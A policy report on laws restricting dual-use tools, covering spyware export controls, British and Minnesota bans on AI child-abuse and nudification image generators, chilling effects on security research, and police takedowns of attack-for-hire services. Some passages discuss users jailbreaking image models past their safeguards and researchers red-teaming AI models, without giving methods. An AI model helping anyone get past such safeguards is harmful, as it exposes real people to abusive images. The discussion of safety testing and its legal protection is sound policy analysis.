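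The EU's 2021 export regulation added a test based on how a buyer may use a product. An exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted surveillance product if the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, and an exporter who discovers such a risk has to report it. This test addresses the harm that prompted the 2013 controls more directly than a definition based on countermeasures and execution paths. It does not affect researchers whose work has no connection with surveillance, but it depends on how much the authorities know about the buyer and how willing they are to act.

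Britain kept the Wassenaar controls after leaving the EU. It offers an open general licence that covers many dual-use items but excludes intrusion-software tools and technology for some destinations, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new open general export licence for dual use items*.

### The effect on the spyware trade

The controls changed the behaviour of at least one company. According to the Internet Governance Project, VUPEN, a French business that sold exploits to governments, announced after the 2013 agreement that it would sell only to approved agencies in approved countries. Observers expected it to move to a country outside the arrangement. In 2015 its founder launched a similar business, Zerodium, in the United States, which belonged to the arrangement but had not yet adopted the controls. The timing suggests the trade moved to avoid the controls, though the founder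 may have had other reasons.

Italy's government gave Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it in 2016, after a leak of the company's emails exposed many of its customers. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without the required licence. By then FinFisher was insolvent. These cases show that a government can enforce export controls against a spyware company, but in both cases the authorities acted only after outsiders had investigated the company or published its secrets.

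Other evidence indicates that the trade continued. Hinck reported in early 2018 that revelations about European sales to dictators in the Middle East were still emerging. In 2022 the Greek government acknowledged that it had licensed the export of another spyware product, Predator, to Madagascar. A licence requirement restrains sales only if the government is willing to refuse licences, and it may grant them to support a domestic industry or please an ally.

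Israel does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement but copies its control lists into domestic law. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware abroad for years with government approval. In November 2021 the United States blacklisted NSO. Later that month, the Israeli press reported that the government had cut the number of countries to which companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. The government already had the power to restrict these sales, and foreign pressure probably did more than the wording of the control list to make it use that power.

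It is hard to say how many sales the controls prevented, because companies rarely reveal the customers they gave up and governments publish few details of the licences they refuse. The available cases suggest the controls had a modest effect on spyware companies, while researchers faced years of uncertainty.

The controls have changed little since. ACE has had the same text since May 2022. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, but nothing on intrusion software. The members were due to meet again in December 2026. The EU's current list, the European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025), dates from November 2025. Russia has vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar list, and SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that a growing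 number of states and the EU have responded by adopting their own controls. Governments that want to rewrite the definition of intrusion software, or add AI tools to it, would need Russia's consent or have to adopt their own controls too.

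## Bans on AI tools made to produce sexual abuse images

Laws on hacking tools depend on a program's purpose, its technical function or its supplier's intention. In 2026 Britain and the US state of Minnesota passed laws that define certain AI tools by what they produce. The British laws cover tools for making child sexual abuse images or fake nude images of real people, while Minnesota's covers only fake nudes.

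### Britain's offence on child abuse image generators

Making, possessing or distributing a child sexual abuse image, including one made with AI, was already a crime in Britain, but owning an AI model altered to produce such images was legal. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that offenders were altering ordinary models for this purpose and selling them to one another at a large profit. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. It also found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 victims.

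Parliament addressed this gap in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 72 creates an offence for England and Wales, and two further sections create very similar ones for Northern Ireland and Scotland. Anyone who makes or adapts a thing for producing child sexual abuse images, or for helping to produce them, commits an offence, as does anyone who possesses, supplies or offers to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence also covers a seller who keeps the model on a server and charges for access. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, compared with two for supplying a hacking tool under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act.

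This is a purpose test, but it lacks the word "primarily", which the Cybercrime Convention uses to protect dual-use tools. The offence could therefore cover a model adapted for several purposes if one of them was producing abuse images. The prosecution does not have to show that a supplier wanted anyone to make an image. People charged with possessing or supplying a generator have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who receives a generator without asking for it has a defence to possession if they get rid of it within a reasonable time.

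There are further defences for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom, which regulates online services. An internet company is not liable for merely carrying its users' data or storing it briefly in transit. A company that hosts users' files is not liable if it did not know that a file was a generator when the user uploaded it and it removes the file promptly on finding out.

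Although the Act has become law, its official text still marked the offence as not in force on 25 August 2026, and the government does not seem to have set a start date since.

### Why testers needed their own defence

The owner's permission protects a penetration tester, but not someone who tests whether an image model can produce child abuse images, because if the model fails the test, the tester has made an illegal image. In November 2025, the UK Home Office told Parliament in the *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that the law either blocked companies from doing such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not find out when their safeguards failed.

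A developer might argue that it was testing to prevent crime, which is a defence to the new offence. But it would have to prove this in court while facing a charge connected with child abuse, and few companies would take that risk for a routine safety test.

Section 111 of the Act therefore lets the government create a defence for testers authorised by a minister. They could examine a suspicious model to see whether someone had built or altered it for illegal images, or check whether an ordinary model could produce them. The minister could charge fees and impose conditions, and the regulations could make breaching those conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The bill originally covered only testing related to child abuse images, but Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the government had widened the plan to include extreme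 pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and models that give advice on grooming.

The power to create the defence took effect on 29 June 2026, but the defence protects nobody until Parliament approves the regulations and the minister authorises someone to use them. Even then, it will suit AI companies and established child protection bodies better than independent researchers. Requiring government permission seems justified for this material, because a more open exemption would give offenders an obvious excuse.

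### Minnesota's ban on nudification

A "nudify" tool turns a photograph of a person into a realistic fake nude. The campaign for Minnesota's ban began after one man made such images of 80 women in the state. Three of the victims backed the bill, which passed the state Senate 65 to 0 and the House 132 to 1, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026). Representative Drew Roach, who cast the only vote against it, argued that it did not deal with the root cause. The governor signed the bill on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

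MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes Minnesota as the first state to ban nudification technology outright. Most earlier state laws on fake images punished the people who made or shared them, though Texas and California had passed laws aimed at the operators of nudification services.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, as enacted, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify images with it or nudifying images on their behalf. The ban covers any altered or generated image that shows an intimate part not visible in the original, if a reasonable person would believe the part belonged to an identifiable individual. The law also prohibits anyone from advertising or promoting a service that nudifies images.

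The law carries only civil penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person shown in the image can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages. The ban exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which presumably protects ordinary photo-editing software.

The law contains no exception for testing or for images made with the person's consent, and it does not specify what the owner must know or intend. Liability may therefore depend on how a court reads the word "allow". If a company blocks nude images and a user finds a jailbreak, a court could decide that the company never allowed the result, or that it allowed whatever its product let users do. The second reading would make a company liable for every gap in its safeguards, at up to $500,000 each time.

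### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and the image generator Grok Imagine, sued Minnesota's attorney general on 27 July 2026. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment because it restricted speech based on content and restricted too much speech. According to Coleman's *Musk's X.AI Sues to Stop Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban* (2026), xAI also complained that the law imposes heavy fines for images that need not be sexual or even suggestive. The law's text supports xAI on this point, since its only test for an image is whether an intimate part is visible.

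Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, first on 31 July and again on 4 September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that he refused mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not consider whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him calling the constitutional issues "complex". xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid fines.

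On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The order at most hints that the judges saw a serious question, so it is too early to say whether such a ban is constitutional. There seems to have been no further ruling by early December.

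### Britain's offence on nude images

The British equivalent is section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which applies in England and Wales and has been in force since 29 June 2026. Under this section, it is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use in generating "purported intimate images" of a person, but not to possess such a thing. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

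Under Parliament's unusual test, a tool is supplied for the banned use if a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would think it was. The court can look at the product's name, its advertising and what customers do with it. A seller who sincerely regards an app as a harmless joke may still be guilty. Unlike the German purpose test, this test can also cover someone who sells a program for a worse purpose than its author intended.

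The Act gives suppliers a defence if they prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool to make such images without consent. A developer can therefore cite its safeguards as evidence, and a jailbreak that gets past them does not automatically make the developer guilty. The Act does not define reasonable steps, so a developer would want to keep records of its testing. Testing these safeguards is easier than testing those against child abuse images, because a company can use photographs of adults who have agreed to this use.

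The new testing defence can apply to creating an intimate image without consent, but not to the section 99 offence. This gap matters little to someone who only tries out a tool, since possessing one is legal. It could matter to a researcher who builds a nudification tool for an experiment or passes one to a colleague, but the government can extend the defence to section 99 by regulation.

### A general model, an altered model and a set of instructions

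The three laws give different answers for the same AI product.

| Does the law apply to... | British law on child abuse images | British law on nude images | Minnesota's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| a general image model? | Only if producing abuse images was one of its purposes | Only if a reasonable person would think it was for nude images and its supplier cannot prove reasonable precautions | Yes, if its owner allows users to nudify images without much skill |
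| a version altered to produce the images? | Yes, including possession | Yes, for the person who alters or supplies it | Yes, if its owner lets unskilled users nudify images with it |
| written instructions? | Yes, mainly through a separate offence | Possibly, in electronic form | Probably not, unless they promote a nudification service |

The government says in its factsheet that the child abuse offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets offenders who alter models to produce abuse images. The Act has no exemption for developers, but the offence covers only models made or adapted to produce such images, and that limit should protect developers of ordinary commercial models.

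The law is less clear if someone removes every safeguard from an open-weight image model and publishes the result, which might produce child abuse images along with everything else the original refused. If the person wanted only an unrestricted model, it is hard to say that they adapted it for abuse images, so they might escape the British offence. They would be in a weaker position under section 99, because if a reasonable person thought the model was for making nude images, someone who had deliberately removed its safeguards could hardly claim to have taken all reasonable steps.

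Britain already had an offence of possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning an item with advice on sexually abusing children. The offence did not cover advice on making AI-generated abuse images, and the Internet Watch Foundation had found guides with such advice in 2023. Section 75 of the Act extends the offence to these guides. Section 76 creates a similar offence for Scotland, with a maximum of three years in prison and a defence for people who have a legitimate reason to possess the item. The official text also marked these sections as not in force in August 2026.

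The main child abuse offence could also cover some instructions, because a "thing" includes electronic information and the offence extends to "facilitating" the creation of an image. A file of prompts written to make a general model produce abuse images would arguably qualify. If so, Britain has already banned one narrow kind of jailbreak tool, but it is much less certain that the same drafting could work for other kinds.

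### Why these laws are easier to draft

Using a password cracker may be lawful or criminal, depending on whether the user has permission, but a child sexual abuse image is illegal whoever makes it. The drafters of these bans could therefore define the tool by its output alone.

Hardly anyone needs such a tool for defence, either. So few people have a good reason to handle an abuse image generator that the Act can list them and require the remaining testers to apply for authorisation. The Cybercrime Convention's comparison with counterfeiting therefore fits these generators much better than it fits hacking tools.

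Both advantages are weaker for nude images. An adult may consent to one, so you cannot tell from the image alone whether anyone did wrong. The British offence therefore includes a defence for those who took reasonable steps to prevent images without consent. Minnesota's law applies whether or not the person consented, which makes it simpler to enforce but easier to attack as too broad.

### General models and foreign websites

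None of these laws settles what the developer of a general model owes to people its users harm. If a company learns that its image model sometimes produces child abuse images and does nothing about it, section 72 probably does not apply, because the company did not make the model for that purpose. Minnesota's law puts much more pressure on developers but does not specify what precautions would be enough. Some companies also act against users directly. MPR News reported that xAI had begun suing people it accused of evading Grok's blocks to make sexual images of others without their consent.

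These laws are harder to enforce against tools hosted abroad. Both British offences can apply to British nationals and companies acting abroad, and someone who supplies a tool to a customer in England may be liable wherever they live. But the police cannot easily arrest an anonymous operator overseas. Minnesota's law gives its courts jurisdiction whenever the victim lives in the state, but a judgment has little effect if nobody can find the operator or the operator's money.

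The authorities can more easily pressure the businesses that such an operator depends on. A British company that hosts a banned generator loses its protection if it learns about the file and leaves it online. Minnesota's advertising ban applies to anyone who promotes a nudification service, even if the service's owner is out of reach. However, Minnesota's law expressly preserves Section 230, the federal statute that generally shields online services from liability for what other people post. Like section 3A, the British rule also has the drawback of discouraging checks, because a host is safe as long as it does not know what its users have uploaded.

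## What the laws did to security research

German judges took almost two years to explain that section 202c did not cover ordinary security work, and British courts have still not settled what "likely" means in section 3A. Meanwhile, researchers have had to decide for themselves whether to keep publishing. Some feared legal consequences and abandoned, hid or moved work that was probably lawful, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

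The evidence of how these laws affected security research is uneven. The most reliable accounts come from people who withdrew work and explained why at the time. Surveys cover far more people but mostly record fears. Companies lobbying against a proposed rule have also predicted a great deal of harm, but they had a strong incentive to predict the worst.

### Tools and exploits that people withdrew

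The German programmer Benjamin Schieder developed ROCKate, a privacy program connected with the anonymity network Tor. On 6 July 2007, the day section 202c cleared the legislature, he told a Tor mailing list that he would stop developing and distributing it (Schieder, 2007, *End of ROCKate soon*). He said the waters were "too hot for me to tread in" and invited others to take over. Another member replied that he had nothing to worry about unless ROCKate was meant for crime, which is roughly what the Constitutional Court said two years later. Schieder admitted that he was perhaps "a bit paranoid" but was unwilling to take the risk.

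Stefan Esser published a series of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, along with exploits to prove them. On 10 August 2007 he replaced the exploits with a notice saying that such programs were now illegal "because someone COULD use them to commit crimes". According to SecurityFocus' *German anti-hacker law* (2007), he did not think a reasonable prosecutor would pursue researchers, but he considered the risk too great. The blog post *Repercussions of bad German laws on security research* (2009) describes a researcher who tried to download one of the exploits in September 2009 and found only the notice, four months after the Constitutional Court had rejected Esser's reading of the law.

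The German security company n.runs, which had more resources, changed its mind much sooner. Its engineer Thierry Zoller had removed BTCrack, a tool for cracking Bluetooth connections. In late August, an anonymous contributor to the Bugtraq mailing list (2007) accused the German security scene of "paranoia" and challenged n.runs to release another of its tools and let the courts decide. On 25 September, the company put BTCrack back online, added source code for a Linux version and encouraged other German researchers to do the same, as Zoller (2007) announced in *n.runs AG puts §202 law to the test*.

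The law also worried people abroad. HD Moore, the American who created Metasploit, said "I'm staying out of Germany" in Dark Reading's *Hacking Germany's New Computer Crime Law* (2007). He thought almost everything in Metasploit could fall under section 202c. Thomas Dullien, who ran the German company Sabre Security, was less worried about his product because it contained no exploits, but he said the company had to avoid selling to "dodgy" customers. Supporters of the law would presumably count that precaution as a success.

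In the clearest case involving a large company, export rules led Hewlett-Packard (HP) to withdraw in September 2015 as sponsor of Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest at a security conference in Tokyo. HP's Zero Day Initiative had bought every flaw that contestants demonstrated and had immediately told the affected product's maker. In a statement quoted in *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* (Lemos, 2015), HP blamed "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses" in countries that belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. A spokeswoman told Threatpost that HP had found "no clear path" to transferring the research quickly without breaking the rules.

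Dragos Ruiu, who organised the Pwn2Own contest, called HP's withdrawal as sponsor the first "bona fide research casualty" of the new Wassenaar wording (Ruiu, 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*). He said the contest would go on without HP. *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions* (Goodin, 2015) reports his claim that HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the changes, but HP's spokeswoman would not confirm the figure. The 2017 exemption for vulnerability disclosure seems to cover most of what HP was doing, since the flaws went straight to the companies that could fix them.

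The same year, Grant Willcox, an undergraduate at Northumbria University in England, published a dissertation on getting past EMET, a free Microsoft program that makes flaws harder to exploit. He left out several pages describing his exploits, writing that "the Wassenaar Arrangement and the uni's ethics board" had forbidden him to release them, according to The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015). The Wassenaar controls don't cover exploits themselves or published technology, so they probably did not require him to remove anything. The ethics board may have misread the controls or had its own objections. Threatpost described the case as one of the few publicly reported casualties of the arrangement.

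These cases are a handful of withdrawals, at least one of which lasted only weeks. None of the people involved described a threat from a prosecutor, but they gave up real work. Apart from Willcox, who also had his university to deal with, they blamed a specific law.

### Surveys of researchers

Three surveys suggest that the fear is much more common than the few documented withdrawals. In 2015 NTIA, the US agency that later supported an exemption for AI research, brought together companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss how people report security flaws. One of their working groups ran an online survey, published as NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had posted to security mailing lists. The CyberUp Campaign, which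 wants to change Britain's Computer Misuse Act, published its own survey in *Bringing the UK's cyber laws into the 21st century* (2023).

| Survey | People who answered | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 414 researchers, about half of them American | What makes you hesitate to report a flaw? | 60% chose the threat of legal action |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 vulnerability researchers | Have you ever feared legal action over your research? | 49% said yes |
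| CyberUp Campaign | 25 of the 79 British professionals surveyed | Is the Computer Misuse Act a barrier to your work? | 60% said yes |

The NTIA question covered flaws that people had already found, so it measured hesitation about reporting them, not abandoned research. Respondents could choose several reasons. Despite their worries, 92 per cent usually reported flaws privately to the maker or through an intermediary, which is the kind of coordinated disclosure the working group wanted to promote. Another 4 per cent usually told nobody. The group included security researchers, a civil liberties group, Microsoft and SAP, so it did not represent only one side. It acknowledged that its methods probably favoured people who had reported flaws before.

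Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of California, San Diego, asked respondents whether they had feared legal action and whether that fear had affected their work. About a quarter of all respondents, and slightly more than half of those who had feared legal action, had changed or abandoned a project because of it. To avoid leading respondents, the team listed legal concerns alongside four other reasons for not studying a product, such as a lack of data or time. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the others. One person had kept quiet about a flaw for ten years, another had destroyed their notes, and some had published anonymously.

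In the same survey, 22 per cent had received a legal threat, but only two of the 110 had ever been defendants in court. Respondents' comments mostly described letters and emails in which manufacturers cited licence terms or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The results are therefore better evidence about the power of companies' lawyers than about bans on hacking tools.

The team also had four security researchers ask 75 companies for permission to test their products. Excluding companies they could not reach and conversations that broke down, 13 of 33 companies agreed when an academic asked, but only 2 of 20 agreed when an independent researcher asked. The owner's permission matters because German and British law both give testers much more protection when they have it. Two other researchers withdrew from this part of the study because they feared retaliation by companies, some of which helped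 to fund their work, and changing the criminal law would not remove that fear.

CyberUp's figures are much weaker. The 60 per cent in the table represents 15 people. CyberUp also estimates that British firms may have lost 16,850 employees to competitors in more permissive countries. It based this on three of 17 respondents, who said they had lost 50 or more, and applied that share to all 1,979 firms in the sector. CyberUp Campaign's *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), prepared for members of parliament, gives the number of lost employees as 17,750 without explaining the change.

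Respondents also told CyberUp that, because of the Act, they had abandoned or never started about a third of their threat investigations and over a third of their vulnerability research. The campaign concluded that a better law would have made the benefits of vulnerability research at least three times as large, but completing the missing third would increase the work done by only about half.

When CyberUp invited people to take its 2023 survey, it told them that their answers would inform the government's decision on reform. For its next survey, in 2024, it asked for "indisputable evidence" to convince ministers. Everyone who answered the 2023 question about a new legal defence supported one, which suggests that few sceptics took part. The 2023 survey also covered the whole Act, and its examples mostly involve access to other people's systems, so it gives little indication of how much section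 3A deters toolmakers.

### Predictions made while lobbying

American companies made some of the most alarming predictions in 2015, while trying to stop the proposed export rule on intrusion software. Two of them, Synack and Symantec, would have had to pay for licences and lawyers under the rule. Synack, a security company, worked with researchers in 35 countries, and its co-founder Mark Kuhr told Lemos that restrictions on sharing knowledge across borders would make its business untenable. Symantec warned that its American staff might need a licence for anything beyond a cursory conversation with foreign colleagues about a new flaw.

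The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal that July, so nobody found out how accurate these predictions were. Other countries had already adopted controls, and HP's withdrawal as a sponsor shows that licensing could obstruct defensive work in practice, though losing one sponsor is much less serious than the collapse of an industry.

Some comments were more useful because they explained exactly which activities the wording would affect. Bratus, for example, could study devices for electricity grids only under confidentiality agreements, so he could not rely on the exemption for published research. He also pointed out that participants in security competitions and courses learn by breaking deliberately flawed software. He argued that the rule would cover tools for running these exercises, as well as sealed environments for studying malware. The 2017 changes later protected those environments,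 which supports his reading of the text but does not show how many researchers would have stopped working.

The 2007 predictions about the German law were only partly accurate. Dullien told Dark Reading that no company could comply with section 202c as written, and he expected the Constitutional Court to strike it down. The court left it in force but interpreted it narrowly. Felix Lindner, who had warned legislators about the bill, thought it would drive good researchers abroad or underground and make it unsafe for them to discuss their work at conferences. The withdrawals that summer partly confirmed his prediction, but n.runs soon began publishing openly again.

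### Why the effect is hard to measure

Esser replaced his exploits with a notice, but most people who give up a project do not announce it. A student who chooses a safer thesis topic, for example, leaves no record of the one they avoided. Yet in copyright proceedings, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that researchers had put "very little in the record" to show that the law was deterring them. The Copyright Office made a similar point about AI research in 2024.

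Surveys cannot fully solve this problem. People who have had trouble with the law may be more willing to respond, which would exaggerate the effect, but people who left the field years ago are no longer on the mailing lists, which would understate it. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited 1,369 people to take their survey, but only 158 opened it, and there is no way to tell which bias was stronger.

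It is also hard to know which law led a researcher to drop a project. A researcher in Germany may worry at once about the ban on tools, the offence of unauthorised access, copyright and the terms of a software licence. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues note that even the researcher may be unable to separate these reasons. Most surveys cover legal action in general, so their results cannot show what would happen if a legislature repealed only one offence.

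One could compare how many exploits German researchers published before and after August 2007 with the numbers from other countries. But some researchers publish anonymously, and others can move their tools to a foreign server. A fall in German publications might therefore mean that researchers had moved their work abroad or removed their names from it, rather than stopped publishing.

### Fear without prosecutions

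Prosecutors have given researchers little reason to fear the tool bans themselves. *German hacker-tool law snares...no-one* (Rasch, 2009) found that nobody had faced prosecution under section 202c in almost two years. The known British and American cases mainly involve people who sold tools to criminals or carried out attacks themselves. A sceptic could say that researchers were more afraid than the record of prosecutions justified.

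Esser's notice overstated the law, at least as the judges later read it. Dullien suggested that a shop assistant could be guilty of a crime for selling Windows to a customer who announced plans to hack a bank. These warnings helped the campaign against section 202c, but they may also have frightened programmers who had no lawyer to consult.

Still, fear of prosecution does harm even if no one is prosecuted. Schieder stopped work on ROCKate, and its users lost their developer whether or not a prosecutor would ever have charged him. The German legislature also shares responsibility for the misunderstanding. Adding the word "primarily" to the statute would have hindered prosecutors very little and might have reassured many of the people who withdrew their work.

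The laws seem to deter people working alone the most. n.runs could afford to test the law and defend itself if necessary. Someone who writes a program for free has much less reason to take even a small risk of prosecution, and has no employer to pay for a lawyer.

Sceptics also reply that security research and open-source tools kept growing while these laws were in force. Metasploit is now an established product, despite its creator's fears in 2007, and Rasch wrote that section 202c had not reduced the spread of hacking tools in Germany or elsewhere. This is good evidence against the claim that the laws crippled the field. It does not rule out a smaller loss, because demand for security work was probably growing too, and the field could have expanded even as some researchers gave up. But Rasch's observation also weakens the case for the law, because criminals had kept their tools while some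 researchers had withdrawn theirs.

### AI researchers and account bans

For researchers who test AI models, losing an account is a more immediate risk than prosecution, because a company can close it without going to court or proving what they intended. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited jailbreaking and much other safety research. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts, Midjourney most often.

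The paper's 23 authors were mostly AI researchers who would benefit from the protection they proposed. One was Reid Southen, the artist whose Midjourney bans the Copyright Office later considered. The authors based their account of the problem on informal discussions with each other and with colleagues, and they withheld most details of the suspensions to protect people's anonymity. They acknowledged that the sample was imperfect because it left out anyone who had been too worried to start research.

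According to these discussions, many researchers waited to see what happened to others before trying anything similar. Some chose milder tests, such as testing text instead of offensive images. Others shared their results only with close contacts because they did not know whether publishing a jailbreak would cause trouble. This makes findings harder to reproduce and can delay warnings to the public.

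Longpre and colleagues also observed that most researchers concentrated on models from two companies. The researchers favoured Meta's Llama 2 because they could download it, and OpenAI's models partly because many people used them and the company often enforced its rules loosely. The bans may therefore have redirected research more than they reduced it. That is still a problem if the models with the strictest enforcement receive the least outside testing.

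Legal action is much less well documented than the suspensions, which fits the Copyright Office's view that section 1201 was not the main obstacle. The closest example in the paper is OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by the New York Times, where the company alleged that the newspaper's investigation of its model amounted to hacking. Unlike an academic testing a chatbot, the newspaper was already suing OpenAI.

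Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise researchers two safe harbours, which are protections for people who meet stated conditions. Under the first, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and make no claim under section 1201. Under the second, it would protect researchers' accounts, either by letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance or by offering a proper appeal after a suspension.

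At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith, even in their existing promises to security researchers, so a researcher could not know in advance whether the protection would apply. The paper argued that companies should not make the final decision.

Such promises would not prevent a criminal prosecution, for instance if a test produced an illegal image. But companies can change them quickly, without waiting for a legislature. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the wording still left some doubt about what it covered.

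## Whether restricting tools reduces attacks

The harm these laws do to research might be acceptable if they also prevented many attacks. Nobody seems to have measured whether break-ins became rarer in Germany or Britain after those countries banned the supply of hacking tools. Measuring this would be hard because an intruder can get a tool in one country and use it in another. The best evidence comes from police action against websites that sell attacks, since researchers can count the attacks before and after the websites close.

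### Booters and the police

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks, often for $10 to $20 a month, to customers who need no technical skill. Some operators say they help clients test their own servers, which would make a booter a dual-use tool. Most customers, however, use booters illegally, for instance to disconnect opponents from online games.

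Many booters send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers can observe these attacks with honeypots, decoys that pose as such servers and record who is under attack. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used honeypot records to model the weekly number of attacks between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for the season and the long-term rise in attacks. It found five periods when the number of attacks fell well below the model's prediction. Each came soon after a police action, a court case or a similar event.

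The longest-lasting falls in attacks came after events that made many booters hard to find at once. In October 2016, the website HackForums closed its section for booter advertisements after its owner spoke to an FBI agent by phone. Attacks fell by about 30 per cent for 13 weeks. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 domain names and announced three arrests, which took seven working booters offline. Attacks were about 32 per cent below the predicted number for ten weeks. Removing a single large booter, Webstresser, in April 2018 had a smaller effect. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled, probably because booter users were retaliating against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

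Punishing operators had no consistent effect. Attacks fell after courts sentenced the creators of Mirai, malware that used hijacked household devices for attacks, but the fall varied widely between countries and other events may have contributed. The model shows no significant fall after the sentencing of Adam Mudd, a British teenager who sold attacks.

The researchers started from the falls and then looked for events to explain them, so they acknowledge that they could have credited the police with a fall that had another cause. Their most convincing result concerns Google adverts that Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought from December 2017 to June 2018. The adverts warned people in the UK who searched for booters that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets, which serve as a rough comparison group, grew faster than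 before. Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked because many potential customers believed that using a booter was effectively legal. If so, publicising an existing law helped, and doing that is much cheaper than enforcing the law against every operator.

Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the December 2018 takedown using traffic from a large internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction and saw one booter quickly return under a new domain name.

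### The larger takedowns of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. It seized another 13 in May 2023. The NCA also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compares four records of attacks: two networks of honeypots, alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets, so they had little reason to play down the results.

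| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Webstresser taken down, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
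| FBI seizes 13 domains, May 2023 | No significant fall | – | Vu and colleagues |

Of the 48 booters that lost domains in December 2022, 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 booters that lost domains in May 2023 came back. Nine of them had also lost a domain in December, and they set up replacements faster the second time.

The booters that returned after December had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before, yet the total number of attacks recovered. Customers probably moved to other booters, including new ones. Switching to a substitute after losing a tool or service is called displacement. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

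Even the six-week fall may be partly seasonal. Attacks often dip around Christmas, and two of the four records show a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. But 23 of the 48 booters never returned, and HackForums users began to discuss arrest as a real danger. Five years earlier, they had mostly mocked the police as incompetent.

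In a further operation in April 2026, police from 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings to users, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. Judging by the British adverts, the warnings may do more to reduce attacks than the takedowns, but there seems to be no study of the operation's effect yet.

### Illegal copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a better guide than booters to what happens when the authorities go after a tool that defenders need, because booters have few honest customers, while both hired testers and criminals use Cobalt Strike. The criminals use cracked copies, usually of older versions. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Health-ISAC and Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, to seize domain names and take down servers that hosted these copies, as Vumetric's *Microsoft and Fortra crack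 down on malicious Cobalt Strike servers* (2023) reported. Health-ISAC is a group that shares warnings about cyberattacks among healthcare organisations.

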